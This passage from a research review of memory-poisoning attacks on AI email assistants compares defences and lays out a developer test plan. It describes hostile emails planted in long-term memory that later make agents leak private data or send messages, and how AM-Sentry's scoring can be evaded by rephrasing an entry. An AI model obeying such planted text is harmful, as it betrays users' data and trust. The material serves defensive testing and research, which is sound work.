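The next table shows the results for each defence on Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then utility, which is the average percentage of ordinary tasks completed across seven categories with no attack under way. A dash means the defence doesn't apply to that type of memory.

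| Defence | Explicit list | Mem0 | Transcript search | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 / 74 | 80 / 94 | 85 / 99 | 100 / 86 |
| Typed-only rule | – | 10 / 76 | 5 / 89 | 5 / 75 |
| Session rule | 0 / 54 | 5 / 66 | 5 / 71 | 0 / 57 |
| Length cap | 85 / 59 | 20 / 79 | 30 / 89 | – |
| Taint labels and sink blocking | 0 / 51 | 0 / 65 | 0 / 71 | 0 / 57 |

Das and colleagues summarise the defences as cutting attack success to 0–5% in most configurations, which holds for 10 of the 14 combinations here. The worst exception is the length cap on an explicit list, which left attack success at 85% and lowered utility from 74% to 59%. Short instructions fit under the cap, and splitting a longer one across entries doesn't stop the attack, because the software loads the whole list every time.

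The session rule stops the assistant from storing anything after it has read the inbox, yet one attack in 20 got through with Mem0 and one with transcript search. One in 20 also worked on an assistant with no memory. These attacks probably worked because the hostile email was still in the inbox and the assistant read it again during the sensitive chat. Taint labels stop this route because the second reading taints the session.

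GPT-5-mini resisted the attack better on some types of memory:

| Defence | Explicit list | Mem0 | Transcript search | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 / 62 | 85 / 80 | 80 / 99 | 60 / 84 |
| Typed-only rule | – | 0 / 69 | 0 / 84 | 0 / 71 |
| Session rule | 0 / 51 | 0 / 62 | 0 / 72 | 0 / 60 |
| Length cap | 0 / 53 | 0 / 76 | 15 / 88 | – |
| Taint labels and sink blocking | 0 / 40 | 0 / 54 | 0 / 71 | 0 / 58 |

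The length cap looks much better here, but its zero successful attacks on the explicit list are weak evidence that it works. Even without any defence, the attack on that memory worked in only three of 20 cases, all of them among the four tax cases.

Das and colleagues tested GPT-5, a larger model, with the emails they had refined against GPT-5-mini, because running the search against GPT-5 would have cost too much. The emails succeeded in 70% of cases with transcript search, 35% with the sliding window, 5% with the explicit list and none with Mem0. An attacker targeting GPT-5 would refine the emails against GPT-5 itself, so these figures are probably too low. The 0% for Mem0 is especially doubtful, since the same emails had worked on GPT-5-mini 85% of the time.

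### How much a zero proves

A defence that lets through 1 attack in 30 will often show no failures in a small test. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result can't comfortably rule out:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 independent runs, *p* is 4.9%, so a defence that fails one time in 20 could still pass every run.

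Trojan Hippo's defence figures probably rest on less than that. Every attack success rate in the two tables is a multiple of 5%, and every rate for a single topic is a multiple of 25%. Either the tables report one run per case, or the repeated runs of each case always agreed. Both possibilities leave about 20 independent results per cell, and for 20 runs the formula gives 14%. (The 16% mentioned earlier for MemLineage and PerMIT comes from a slightly wider interval.)

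Even 20 may overstate the number of independent tests, because the four cases in a topic share one attack email. If that email is bad, all four fail together, as happened with GPT-5-mini and the explicit list. If we count only the five separately refined emails, a clean result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. A proof also supports the zeros for taint labels, but the runs are the main evidence for the other defences.

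The order of the harmless sessions matters as well. Das and colleagues shuffled the 100 sessions at random 20 times for two types of memory, with no defence. With the sliding window, the attack succeeded in every case under 14 of the orders and much less often under the other six. The standard deviation of the success rate was 33 percentage points for the sliding window and 43 for transcript search. Testing the sliding window with only one order would have had a 30% chance of making the assistant look much safer than it usually was.

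### Why average utility can mislead

A rule that completely breaks two of seven kinds of task and leaves the other five untouched has an average utility of 5/7, or 71%, which is what the session rule and the taint labels score with transcript search. This average counts each kind of task equally, but a user's requests are rarely spread so evenly. If 80% of a user's requests are of the two broken kinds, the assistant can complete only 20% of them all.

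Das and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their scores. Low scores have large reciprocals, so they pull the mean down sharply. Under the typed-only rule with transcript search, Gemini scored 100% on six tasks and 25% on recalling its own suggestions. The ordinary average is 89%, but the harmonic mean is 7 / (6/100 + 1/25) = 70%. As any score approaches zero, so does the harmonic mean, however good the other six are. If the two broken tasks above each worked 1% of the time, the harmonic mean would be 3.4%.

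A harmonic mean of zero shows that at least one kind of task never works, but not how many kinds fail or whether anyone needs them. The defence may not be the cause. On Gemini, the sliding window scores zero even with no defence, because one task tests recall after about a million tokens and the window has dropped the fact by then.

Weighting the tasks by how often a person needs them is more useful. No public data records what people ask of email assistants with memory, so Das and colleagues made up three plausible users. Applying their weights to Gemini with transcript search gives these utilities:

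| Defence | Attack success | Plain average | Mostly recall | Balanced | Mostly email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Typed-only rule | 5 | 89 | 87 | 94 | 90 |
| Session rule | 5 | 71 | 91 | 82 | 72 |
| Length cap | 30 | 89 | 94 | 92 | 90 |
| Taint labels and sink blocking | 0 | 71 | 90 | 84 | 72 |

The typed-only rule seems to be the best tradeoff for the last two users. For someone who mainly wants the assistant to remember things, the session rule interferes less. But even the "mostly email" user makes 30% of requests for long-term recall and only 27% for the two tasks that taint labels break. Someone like Ruth, who wants help answering clients, might lose far more than the table indicates.

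The reported utility of taint labels may also be too high. One task has the assistant answer an email using facts from earlier chats. Das and colleagues expected the labels to block this, because reading the inbox taints the session, yet Gemini scored 100% on it. They don't explain the result. Perhaps the assistant could complete the test version without reading the inbox first. If the task had failed, the plain average would be 56% instead of 71%.

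### A defence that relies on a model's judgment

All the defences in Trojan Hippo are fixed software rules. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested a defence in which a language model judges each memory, and it preserved much more of the assistant's usefulness.

The GhostWriter attack plants false information through emails and calendar invitations, for example by announcing that a colleague's address has changed. The researchers ran 16 scenarios, five times each, on five agents with memory. They tested each agent with four models in turn: Llama 3.1 8B on their own workstation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini through the providers' online services. Each agent's memory already held a simulated working week of 32 emails and invitations. With no defence, the agents stored the attacker's content about 98% of the time, and it changed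 what they did later about 60% of the time.

When GPT-5.4-mini checked the planted emails for prompt injection, it caught 85% of those written as commands but only 6% of those written as polite information.

The defence, AM-Sentry, judges entries before storage and can judge them again at retrieval. It has three levels of strictness for storage. The middle one has a model score each entry between 0 and 1 on four properties, then combines the scores:

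- usefulness = 0.6 × future utility + 0.4 × reliability, which must be above 0.4;
- vulnerability = type × (1 − origin), which must be below 0.6.

The type value is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin value is 1.0 for the user, 0.2 for an untrusted email and 0 for an unknown source. If Ruth's false bookkeeper note had come from an untrusted email, it would score 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4 as a preference and 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08 as a contact, and pass either way. A workflow from the same email would also pass, at 0.56. Of the listed types, only an instruction would fail, at 0.8, so an attacker can get past the vulnerability check by phrasing the entry as another type. The usefulness check doesn't help much, since an entry that the judge considers essential but wholly unreliable still scores 0.6. In the tests,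 this level still let 70–84% of planted entries into memory with Gemini.

The strictest level scores seven properties and rejects anything that looks too likely to change the agent's behaviour. A second model then checks for signs that the attacker's text has manipulated the first. This cut the share of planted entries stored to an average of 15% with three of the models, though Llama still stored 77%. With the retrieval check added, the whole attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on average, or 20% with Llama.

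Torres and colleagues found little loss of utility when they tested recall and tool use on the simulated week, including facts that had changed, such as a rescheduled meeting. On the A-Mem agent, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by no more than 0.04 with most models. Utility fell more for ExpeL, an agent that stores past action plans, and for agents using Llama, which also rejected honest entries.

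AM-Sentry looks much less disruptive than the session rule or taint labels, but the security figures aren't comparable. Torres and colleagues did not let the attacker adapt to the defence, and they chose its weights by intuition. The 12% is therefore probably the least a developer should expect.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-5-mini came out in 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Tests on later models suggest that the problem persists. Pulipaka and colleagues tracked planted entries from storage to their effect on behaviour in a setup like Mem0's, using models that included GPT-5.5. The attacker's intended effect appeared in 41.0–73.9% of conversation tests, and the rate reached 66% in tests where the assistant used tools on a related task.

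*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Luna on five memory systems. The agent received one hostile tool result in its first task, then worked through up to 59 more tasks. The attacker wanted it to send a certain email or Slack message, transfer $10, or recommend a hotel, so the test measures control over the agent, not theft of private data. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in a later session. In the last column, the tasks came from several kinds of work, and memory already held about 50 harmless conversations.

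| Memory system | Original attack | Attack refined for that memory | Mixed tasks, memory already full of other chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46 | 71 | 31 |
| Graphiti | 25 | 30 | 13 |
| Letta | 17 | 51 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 15 | 40 | 22 |
| Memora | 39 | 67 | 45 |

Refining the attack raised its success rate on every system and tripled it on Letta. With an empty memory, Letta looked like one of the more vulnerable systems, but it blocked every attack once its memory held older conversations. Letta includes a small core of memory in every chat, and the older conversations probably kept the planted entry out of that core. A developer's conclusion about Letta would therefore have depended on whether they tested it with an empty or a full memory.

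The ranking also depended on the model. With the same refined attacks, Graphiti retrieved the planted content for 38% of later tasks under GPT-5.4-mini, but the agent acted on it in only 0.3% of them. With Memora, GPT-5.4-mini did what the attacker wanted in 85% of runs, more often than GPT-5.6-Luna did.

Yang and colleagues did not test any defences, and their tests did not include models from Anthropic or Google. Rules enforced by software should still work with newer models because they don't depend on the model's behaviour. Judges such as AM-Sentry do, so developers need to retest them with each model.

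### A test plan

A developer needs test accounts filled with invented data, plus an email address and a web server to stand in for the attacker's. The file, the memory and the inbox should each contain a different made-up detail, so that any leak can be traced to its source.

Tests should cover every order in which the assistant can read an outside file, use memory, call a connector and send something out. There are 24 such orders, and a new chat can begin at any of the three gaps between steps, which gives 8 variations of each order and 192 arrangements in all. The 48 arrangements that end with the send should get the most runs. ZombieAgent followed one of these: file, memory, new chat, connector, send. OpenAI's rule covered a connector followed by memory, so a test of that order alone would have passed.

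Tests should span at least two chats. Dash and colleagues point out that widely used benchmarks, including AgentDojo, measure an attack in the session where the hostile text arrives, so an assistant could pass them all and still leak stored data in a later chat. The later chat should contain no hostile text, so that only memory can carry the attack. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tests Claude Code and OpenClaw this way, and reports separately how often the agent stores a planted rule and how often it later leaks data. If a background process updates memory, the tester has to wait for it to run before opening the second chat.

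**Each barrier needs its own test.** A strong first barrier can hide a weak second one. When Pulipaka and colleagues attacked Claude Sonnet 4.6 with entries meant to change its use of tools, only 15 got into memory, too few to show how such entries affect its later behaviour. They therefore measured storage, retrieval and behaviour separately. A developer can put a malicious entry directly into memory and replace the model with a script that always requests the forbidden action. If the software allows the request, the assistant has been relying on the model to refuse.

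Each test case needs several random orders of harmless chats, run with both a nearly empty memory and one that holds many entries.

Tests should let the attacker adapt by searching afresh for a working attack after every change to the defence. Rewordings of one attack idea don't count as separate evidence, so Gao and colleagues grouped the cases in MemPoison into families. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, a developer needs 299 independent runs with no successful attack.

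The developer should test the same assistant on its normal tasks with no attack, weighting the tasks by what its users ask for. The developer should record the results for each kind of task separately, so that a good average doesn't hide one that always fails.

**Retesting after cleanup.** *MemSecBench* (2026) follows a malicious memory through to its repair, which most tests leave out. Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because an agent that acts on a planted entry can record what it did and so store the instruction again. With the refined attacks in MemoryDojo, 37–63% of the sessions that retrieved hostile content retrieved at least one copy that the agent had written this way.

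The logs show which part failed:

| What went wrong | What the logs show |
|---|---|
| The list of sources has a gap | A new memory entry from a chat that read outside text, with no flag on the chat |
| A background process ignores the rule | An entry that appears after the chat closed, without the chat's label |
| The block comes too late | Memory loading and then a connector call in one chat, with the block after the call or missing |
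| Retrieval follows links to other entries | Text in the model's context that the memory search did not return |
| The list of sinks has a gap | An outgoing request with no check before it, or a visit to the test server that the assistant's log lacks |
| The user approved without reading | A send approved within a second or two, or under an old "Always allow" |
| Copies survived the clean-up | The planted detail in an entry newer than the one deleted |
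| The rule is too strict | Refused requests in chats with no attack |
| The model refused, so the rule went untested | No request to the blocked tool anywhere in the chat |

The assistant's answers are a poor substitute for these records. In Trojan Hippo, Gemini with no defence still completed the user's request in 78–90% of the attacked runs, so a user would rarely have noticed anything wrong. Someone testing a product from outside can't see most of these records and must rely on what reaches the test address and server, plus any compliance logs the product offers.

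Searching outgoing traffic for the made-up details will miss data that the model has paraphrased or encoded, for example in the time of an appointment. A tester can catch more of these leaks by running a case several times with one invented income and several times with another. If anything an outsider could observe differs consistently between the two sets of runs, information about the income is leaking, even if no single request looks suspicious.

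The developer needs to repeat the whole plan after changing the model or adding a connector, a source of memory, or a new action on an existing connector. A new action may be a sink that no rule covers yet. For a new connector, the developer can start with the arrangements that include it, then rerun the ordinary tasks, because a connector that counts as a source may block sending in chats that used to allow it.
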